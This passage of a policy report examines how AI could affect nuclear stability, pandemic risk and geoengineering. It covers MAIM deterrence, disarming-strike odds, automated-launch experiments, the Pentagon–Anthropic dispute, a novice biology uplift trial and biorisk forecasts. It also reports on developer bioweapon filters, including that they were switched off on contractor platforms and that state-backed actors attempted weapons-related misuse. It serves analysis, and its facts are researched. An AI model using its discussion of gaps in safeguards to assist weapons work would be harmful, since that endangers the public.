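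MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would see, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival has harmed anyone, relying on intelligence about a computing project. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this intelligence would be unreliable, that no clear threshold marks when a project becomes intolerable, and that a state's threat to act isn't credible. Under MAIM, an error like the false report about the Chinese ship could lead to an attack on a data centre.

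*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and would become dangerously unstable. Iran bombed commercial data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but missile strikes between two nuclear powers would be far more dangerous.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When they play only once, both countries choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

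Repeated play can change that result. Suppose each side gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each side also stops cooperating for good once the other has sabotaged it. If p is the chance that another round follows, cooperation pays when

3 / (1 − p) ≥ 4 + 2p / (1 − p)

which means that p must be at least 50%. A government that expects the winner to dominate permanently sees little chance of another round, so it has a reason to choose sabotage now. Its belief in lasting dominance can have this effect even if the belief is false.

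Some of MAIM's critics would rather make each side less afraid of the other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr adds mutual restraint and reassurance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Inspectors would now struggle to tell the two apart without seeing a country's military and commercial secrets.

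### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

AI could also make a state doubt its second-strike capability. It might help an enemy track submarines and mobile missile launchers, shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike, or break into the networks that carry launch orders. A threatened state might respond by building more weapons or preparing to launch them sooner. AI could remove the capability altogether only if it improved these methods greatly and the threatened state couldn't counter them in time.

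The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that a successful disarming strike is very unlikely against a state that has prepared its forces well. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse.

Suppose the attacker must destroy 100 targets and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is

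0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the success rate against each weapon rises to 99.9%, there is still about a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single weapon could destroy a city.

The defender can make its forces harder to find by using decoys and moving the forces at random. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who uses theoretical computer science to argue that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. An attacker might settle for an approximate answer, but missing even two submarines would be a disaster. AI can also help the defender hide its forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) includes deception among the military uses of AI that the United States should pursue.

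A near-perfect missile defence looks even harder to achieve. The attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably, and engineers can't test a national system against a full attack. Even after someone invents a better weapon, a government must fund it, build it and train people to use it. Officials and companies will disagree at every stage, and the delays give a rival time to respond.

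This reassuring argument is weakest for cyber operations. The calculation above assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but one flaw in a country's communications could stop all its weapons from receiving orders. Fearon responds that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that isolation doesn't guarantee safety, since the Stuxnet cyberattack damaged an isolated Iranian nuclear facility.

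Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran wargames with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. Players in a game risk nothing, but the result suggests that some leaders might see such access as a chance to strike.

If Fearon is right, the case for preventive attack is also weaker. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country that grew enormously rich through AI would face the same obstacle, so its lead would give it less power over a nuclear-armed rival than many people fear, and D in the earlier inequality would be smaller.

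However, leaders may not accept this reasoning, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what they believe. Fear that a rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon's argument is also less reassuring for countries with few submarines or mobile launchers, and he admits he has no answer to some imaginable forms of AI, such as one that could control leaders' minds.

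States also react to much smaller changes. Fearon notes that American missile defences appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that they can't stop. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A false alarm would be easier to believe in such a crisis.

### Automatic retaliation as a threat

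Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying one out would be close to suicide. Strategists often compare the situation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because only the other driver can still swerve. An automated launch system could have a similar effect by reducing a leader's ability to back down.

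The tactic requires the other side to know about the system, believe that it is switched on and doubt that the leader could secretly stop it. The leader must also accept the risk of a launch by mistake. If two countries both adopted the tactic, neither could back down to avoid a war.

The Soviet Perimeter system was a defensive system meant to guarantee retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs something similar. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a state could also use automation to support an invasion.

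Three experiments in Britain tested this idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version of a second warning, in which Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear attack on Britain and other European countries. In some versions Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

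The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, about half of whom saw each version of the explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, involved about 1,060 people and left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) took part in a third experiment and read both versions in random order.

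Making the threat explicit had a large effect on the public. In the first experiment, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation had a less consistent additional effect.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
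| Higher estimated chance of nuclear use | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect (0.6 points) |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Higher estimated chance of accidental use | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect (1.6 points) |

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not Russia had automated the launch, yet automation made them less willing to cross the line. To explain this, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or may have thought that an automated system would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment didn't test either explanation. The effect on willingness was small, at 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale.

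The scenario left out the hardest part of the tactic, which is convincing an opponent that the system is switched on. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing. The experiments also measured only how people respond to an automated threat, so they don't show whether any leader would risk making one. They suggest that automation might bring a modest advantage. The public expected automation to make an accidental launch more likely, but the experiments can't show whether it would.

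### Wartime pressure on AI safeguards

War, or the fear of it, could also make AI more dangerous. Safety testing takes time, and a government that expects to fight may not want to wait for results or accept limits on how it uses its AI systems. Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues that commercial rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Military programmes are mostly secret, so there is little public evidence of how war affects safeguards on AI. The best-documented case is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

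Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

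According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the Pentagon's central point is that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A commander who learned mid-battle that a contractor objected to the mission would have a serious problem. The law already limits what the military may do, and voters can remove a government but not a company's managers.

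Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. The company has since told the courts that the Pentagon's position would expose American companies to punishment for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The law is also a weak safeguard where legislators haven't yet decided what AI may do. And a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable.

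Courts have so far disagreed, partly because the Pentagon used two separate legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk.

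On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the secretary did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

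The dispute shows that a government can make it very costly for an AI developer to insist on limits, and other companies that sell to the Pentagon have reason to take note. It is weaker evidence that war erodes safeguards. The United States fought Iran in 2026, but the dispute grew out of contract talks, and a government at peace might have wanted the same freedom. Anthropic also went to court instead of giving up its conditions. The conditions covered how the military could use Claude, not how carefully Anthropic tested it, and neither was specifically about nuclear weapons. The effect on safety depends partly on what the Pentagon uses in place of Claude, since a supplier that accepts every lawful use may or may not test its models as thoroughly.

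## AI-assisted biology and the response to a pandemic

An AI system that helps researchers design a vaccine might also help someone cause an outbreak, so careful testing matters especially in biology. AI can affect the harm from an outbreak, whether deliberate or accidental, in two ways. It can change how likely the outbreak is, and it can change how fast people detect it, trace its source and counter it. These correspond to prevention and response in the three-layer model, and a simple formula combines them:

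expected deaths = chance of an outbreak × deaths if it happens

If AI doubled the chance of an outbreak but halved the deaths an outbreak would cause, the expected number of deaths would stay the same. Researchers have studied the chance of an outbreak using a laboratory trial, developers' tests and expert forecasts. Most of the evidence on the response comes from COVID-19.

### A laboratory trial with novices

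Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a working biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks, which required skills that can be used for harmful as well as useful purposes. Of these people, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

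Four people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) who had the internet but no AI. A difference of one person is too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks or to rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

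The AI group did better on smaller measures. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. In the AI group, 69% completed one of the core tasks, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, which includes no effect.

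Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle things. People who used the models more did no better on the task the researchers checked. The models also made mistakes, which novices may not know enough to notice.

The trial leaves many questions unanswered now that models are stronger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes AI agents that work with specialised biology software and laboratory robots, and automated laboratories that reduce the need for years of hands-on training. If machines do the handling, the novices' main difficulty matters less. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, which made their work easier than a real project. The trial also provides no evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's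 errors.

### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known types of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

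In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, that model also fell short, because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, places that model between the lower and higher thresholds for much the same reasons.

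Developers place a model above the lower threshold partly as a precaution. Anthropic isn't fully confident that its models have reached the threshold, but it applies the matching safeguards anyway. Similarly, in July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology without firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions are therefore compatible with the trial's result, though the models Anthropic assessed in 2026 are also much newer than the ones the novices used.

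In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but asked what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan research with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's decision also depends heavily on ratings by a few experts, and the company has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

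The thresholds concern what a model can do, but the danger also depends on who can use it and with what filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets a version with strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for one with fewer restrictions. Filters that are too strict hinder useful research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology requests blocked by Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, because the filter had stopped too many harmless ones. Anthropic kept its restrictions on more sensitive research.

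Filters also protect only the systems they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on the company's models. This happened at a company that takes the danger of bioweapons more seriously than most, though the gap doesn't prove that anyone misused the models.

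In September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its AI models that included five cases of biological research with possible weapons uses, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling examples" of state-backed weapons developers using leading AI models. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO describes the actors as unnamed, so outsiders can't easily check his interpretation. The cases are evidence of attempted misuse, but they don't show how much the models would have added to what the researchers already knew.

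### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
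|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do a demanding piece of laboratory virology | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. There are reasons to doubt that the risk is therefore now 1.5% a year, or about 14% over a decade.

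The two numbers are only consistent if the experts thought early success on the test was unlikely. Someone who gives an overall risk of 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI passes the test, can put the chance of passing at no more than 20%, because

20% × 1.5% = 0.3%

which already uses up the whole risk. Medians from a group don't have to obey this rule, but it shows how much the 1.5% depended on the test result being a surprise.

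In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak, months after o3 had matched the virologists on the test. The median forecast was also lower, at 0.3% again. The panel was different, so the comparison is rough, but these forecasters evidently did not think the test result made the risk five times higher.

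Parry and colleagues had also asked the panel to predict the results of Hong's trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, with 16%. When 65 of the forecasters saw the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel's median would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. But the panel expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

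Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted that safeguards would remove almost nine tenths of the risk added by AI. They assumed that developers would keep the most capable models private and protect them against misuse, and that the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Some developers already publish powerful models for anyone to download, so at least part of that assumption doesn't hold.

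None of these numbers is a forecast of global catastrophe. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic that killed 100,000.

### Where AI has helped the response

On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and social media, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, rating its seriousness three out of five. Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist with the reporting network ProMED, had started on her own alert a few hours earlier and published it, with more detail, about half an hour after HealthMap's. The software was as fast as an experienced person with good contacts, but worse at assessing how much the news mattered.

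Either alert gave governments weeks to prepare. Many in Europe and the Americas took few strong measures until March, so an earlier warning would probably have made little difference to them.

AI had a clearer success at Greece's borders in the summer of 2020. A learning system called Eva used recent test results to choose which arriving travellers border staff would swab next. Its developers estimated that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. Conditions were close to ideal for this kind of software because tests were scarce and results came back within days, so the system could learn from them.

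Hospitals had much less success with AI. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies from 2020 that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 in chest scans or predict how ill patients would become. They judged every model unfit for clinical use because of flawed methods or biased data.

AI helped find at least one useful drug during the pandemic. In February 2020 researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used it to search for existing medicines that might treat Covid-19, and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib. Smaller trials produced encouraging results, and in March 2022 the RECOVERY trial, in which about half of more than 8,000 hospital patients received the drug, found that it reduced deaths by about 13%. The AI search took days, but testing how well the drug worked took many months and thousands of volunteers.

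Attribution means finding out where an outbreak came from and who caused it, if anyone did. In a public contest in 2020, teams used AI models to try to match pieces of engineered DNA to the laboratories that had designed them. The winning team's ten best guesses included the right laboratory about 95% of the time. The DNA came from laboratories that openly share their work, so the result may not carry over to a criminal investigation. Investigators also need records, interviews and samples from the site, and a government can refuse to provide any of them.

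AI may also help officials inform the public. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This would be harder early in an outbreak, because scientists don't yet know many of the answers.

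The main problems in vaccine distribution have been supply and fairness. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Software can forecast demand and plan deliveries, but it can't deliver doses that richer countries have already bought. It can also allocate doses badly. In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals allocated their first 5,000 doses with a formula that selected only seven of about 1,300 resident doctors, many of whom were treating COVID-19 patients. The formula was far simpler than modern AI, but managers still failed to notice the problem before the doctors protested.

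Nearly all of this evidence predates today's models, which could probably do much of the desk work better. No pandemic has tested them yet.

### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, proposed that the world should be able to ready a new vaccine for initial authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The G7 countries backed the idea. Modellers at Imperial College London later estimated that vaccinating people against COVID-19 on that schedule would have prevented more than eight million deaths by the end of 2021.

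Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, one of the fastest ever made, shows how far away the goal is.

| Step | Date | Days since scientists published the virus's genetic sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence published | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Vaccine design final | 13 January | 2 |
| First volunteer vaccinated | 16 March | 65 |
| Large trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| First results of the large trial | 16 November | 310 |
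| US emergency authorisation | 18 December | 342 |

An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster, the total time falls to

1 − f + f/k

of what it was. Suppose that AI could do a fifth of the work ten times faster. The total would fall to 82%, or about 280 days.

AI can help with more than design. Pfizer has said that a machine-learning tool cleaned the data from its vaccine trial in 22 hours, a job that usually took about a month. But the immune system and manufacturing limit how fast the other steps can go. Moderna's volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and immunity takes about two more weeks to build up. Adding those six weeks to the 65 days before the first injection gives 107 days, not counting the time needed to find out whether the vaccine prevents disease. Factories must also make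 the doses and check each batch for contamination.

CEPI plans to do much of the work before an outbreak by developing and testing prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses. AI may be most useful at this stage, when researchers have time to test its suggestions. When an outbreak begins, they could adapt a prototype within days and rely on smaller trials, since they would already know a lot about its safety. The plan works less well against a virus from a family that nobody has prepared for.

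### The Pandemic Agreement and public-health capacity

A vaccine designer needs the genetic sequence of the virus, so the schedule depends on the country with the first cases to share it. Countries don't always share. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending flu samples abroad because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

The Pandemic Agreement is meant to prevent such disputes. The World Health Organization (WHO) records that its governing assembly adopted the agreement as a legally binding treaty on 20 May 2025. Under an annex that governments are still negotiating, countries would rapidly share samples and sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO about 20% of these products as they make them, at least half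 of that as a donation.

Countries can't sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the following month WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to national leaders to help finish the text. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how to set up the advisory group. They now aim to have the annex ready for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

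The discussion about databases matters for AI in particular because researchers train biology models on genetic data, and an outbreak model is only as current as the sequences that laboratories upload. If governments can't agree on who may use the data and what users owe in return, researchers who design vaccines with AI may have to wait for the same permissions as everyone else.

Public-health capacity has also shrunk in important places. The United States, long WHO's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026. WHO's budget for 2026–27 is $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than first planned. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna had produced so quickly. However, stronger international rules on reporting health emergencies took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected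 them.

AI can make up for some of these losses, for example by helping fewer analysts get through more reports, but it can't collect blood samples where a village clinic has closed. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments strengthen their public-health and crisis-communication plans in case prevention fails. Stronger plans would help whether or not AI adds to the danger.

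### Why faster design and a faster response may not cancel out

Suppose, for illustration, that deaths in an outbreak double every week until controls begin, so that starting controls a week sooner halves the total. If AI makes an outbreak r times as likely, expected deaths stay the same only if controls begin sooner by

7 days × log₂(r)

| How much likelier AI makes an outbreak | How much sooner controls must begin |
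|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 days |
| 3 times | 11 days |
| 5 times | 16 days |
| 10 times | 23 days |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the 2025 forecasts is fivefold. Many governments lost more than sixteen days in early 2020, but mostly after the warnings had arrived, so AI would have to speed up decisions as well as detection to save that much time.

The calculation also leaves out natural outbreaks, which a better response would help with too. Suppose a natural epidemic of the same size has a 2% chance of happening each year. The total risk then rises from 2.3% to 3.5%, a factor of about 1.5, and controls would need to begin only about four days sooner. On these assumptions, AI could make human-caused epidemics five times as likely and still save lives overall if there were a fairly modest improvement in the response.

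AI could add to the risk of a pandemic well before it adds to the protection, because a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, whereas a health ministry may take years to buy, test and learn to use the same technology. The protection may also be uneven, and an outbreak can start in a country with few laboratories and spread to the rest. An engineered pathogen might also be worse than a natural one, so treating the two as equal could understate the danger.

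Physical work slows attackers as well as defenders, and the trial with novices supports this. The delay matters more to defenders, however, because they must stop an outbreak quickly, while attackers may have no deadline. AI could also raise the chance of a global catastrophe without changing expected deaths, if it helps contain ordinary outbreaks but makes an uncontrollable one more likely.

Trials, manufacturing and official decisions are slow, and this is well documented. So far, only arguments support the claims that misuse will spread sooner than protection and that the worst outbreaks will become more likely.

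### How false content could slow a response

Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to some of 8,000 people in Britain and the United States, and accurate information to the rest. The false claims reduced the share who said they would definitely get vaccinated by about six percentage points. The experiment measured intentions after a single viewing, so it can't show how many people would have gone unvaccinated.

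AI can write convincing false claims. In a 2023 experiment with about 700 people, Giovanni Spitale and colleagues found that participants were slightly worse at spotting false posts written by GPT-3 than those written by people. Participants were also better at recognising accurate posts as true when GPT-3 had written them, so AI's ability to write convincingly could also help a health ministry.

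More false posts may not do much more damage, though. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that among vaccine posts on Facebook in early 2021, those that fact-checkers had not flagged did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as those flagged as false, mainly because far more people saw them. Many of the unflagged posts were accurate but misleading news stories. Limited attention seems to restrict the harm from false content, and making posts easier to write doesn't create more attention. AI might still help people reach a larger audience by tailoring messages to each reader.

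False reports of an outbreak, if they spread widely, could also cause surveillance systems that use news and social media to overestimate cases. In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, predicted about twice as many flu-related doctor visits as health officials recorded, probably because alarming news coverage led many healthy people to search for symptoms.

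Experiments provide evidence that AI can write persuasive falsehoods and that falsehoods change what people intend to do. No comparable evidence supports the claim that AI-generated content would noticeably slow the response to a real pandemic.

### Disputed origins and conflict between states

In 1979 an outbreak near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials correctly suspected an accident at a weapons facility, but it was 1992 before Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had been responsible.

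The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, while American politicians blamed a Chinese laboratory. Australia called for an independent inquiry that April, and within months China had put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, officially for unrelated trade reasons. Five years after the virus appeared, American intelligence agencies still disagreed about where it came from.

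Governments also make accusations that suit them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the false story that the American military had created AIDS. In 2022, during its invasion of Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons work there and asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with Russia.

These cases show that an outbreak can produce accusations, sanctions and lasting distrust, but none led to war. For an outbreak to lead to war, a government would also have to become convinced that a rival released the pathogen on purpose, fail to get an answer it trusts in time, and retaliate. If both countries had nuclear weapons, the danger of escalation would be the same as in any other crisis between them. This path is plausible, but only argument supports it.

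AI could make the first of those steps more likely simply by making deliberate release easier to believe. It could also make a weak case look authoritative, as it did with the intelligence report on the Chinese ship. As with missile alarms, even an accurate AI tool could be wrong most of the times it flags an outbreak as deliberate, because attacks are rare. If one outbreak in 1,000 is deliberate and the tool is right 99% of the time, only about 9% of the outbreaks it flags would be deliberate.

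Better tools could also help clear an innocent government, if its rivals trust them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, has no inspectors. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but they need access to the site. Even a good AI analysis from one side's intelligence service is unlikely to persuade the other side.

### How much the danger has grown

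Sceptics think people exaggerate AI's contribution to biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on whether AI models could help people plan biological attacks or design new agents, and judged it to be at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. The later trial with novices strengthens the sceptics' case, because it used a much better method and found no significant effect on the main outcome. The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also supports them. The cult had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. It lacked many things besides the knowledge that AI can supply.

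People who worry more reply that the trial tested the models of 2025. Developers have since released several generations, and Anthropic now finds it harder to say that its best models cannot replace rare experts. The trial's range of plausible effects also included AI more than doubling the chance of success on a typical task. Those who worry more add that a small chance matters when the harm could be enormous, and that by the time a trial shows a large effect, the model that caused it may already be widely used.

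The results measured so far favour the sceptics. They are weaker evidence about 2026 models, and they barely cover how much AI helps a skilled team. Repeating the trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as novices, would address both gaps.

Many measures against pandemics are worth having even if AI adds no risk. Prototype vaccines, working clinics and a finished agreement on sharing pathogen samples would save lives in a natural pandemic too. The dispute over how much risk AI adds matters more for filters on AI models, because filters that block dangerous requests may also block vaccine researchers, which would do the most harm during an outbreak. Developers can reduce that harm by approving public-health laboratories for wider access in advance, since an outbreak would leave little time to vet them.

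## AI in decisions about solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight to cool the Earth. A programme might have to run for many decades, whereas a nuclear alarm lasts minutes and an outbreak may last a few years. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release tiny reflective particles, or gases that turn into them, roughly 20 kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

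The cooling lasts only as long as someone keeps replacing the particles. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) puts the particles' half-life at about eight months, so roughly 35% would remain a year after the flights stopped, and 13% after two years. Much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries and keep trapping heat, so within several years temperatures would climb to about where they would have been without the programme. The size of this rapid warming, called termination shock, depends on how much warming the particles had been offsetting. Operators could prevent it by resuming the flights within several months.

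Researchers have published little about AI and solar geoengineering together, and no country runs a large cooling programme. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations.

| Use of AI | What researchers have done | What is still proposed or imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating climate models | Built fast models and tested them on the recent climate | Relying on them to judge a cooling programme |
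| Choosing and adjusting the cooling | Let software control a simplified, simulated climate | Letting software control real particles |
| Monitoring | Told simulated programmes apart by their effects | Tracking a real programme |
| Assigning blame for a drought or flood | Nothing on a real programme, since none exists | Settling a dispute between governments |

### Fast approximations of climate models

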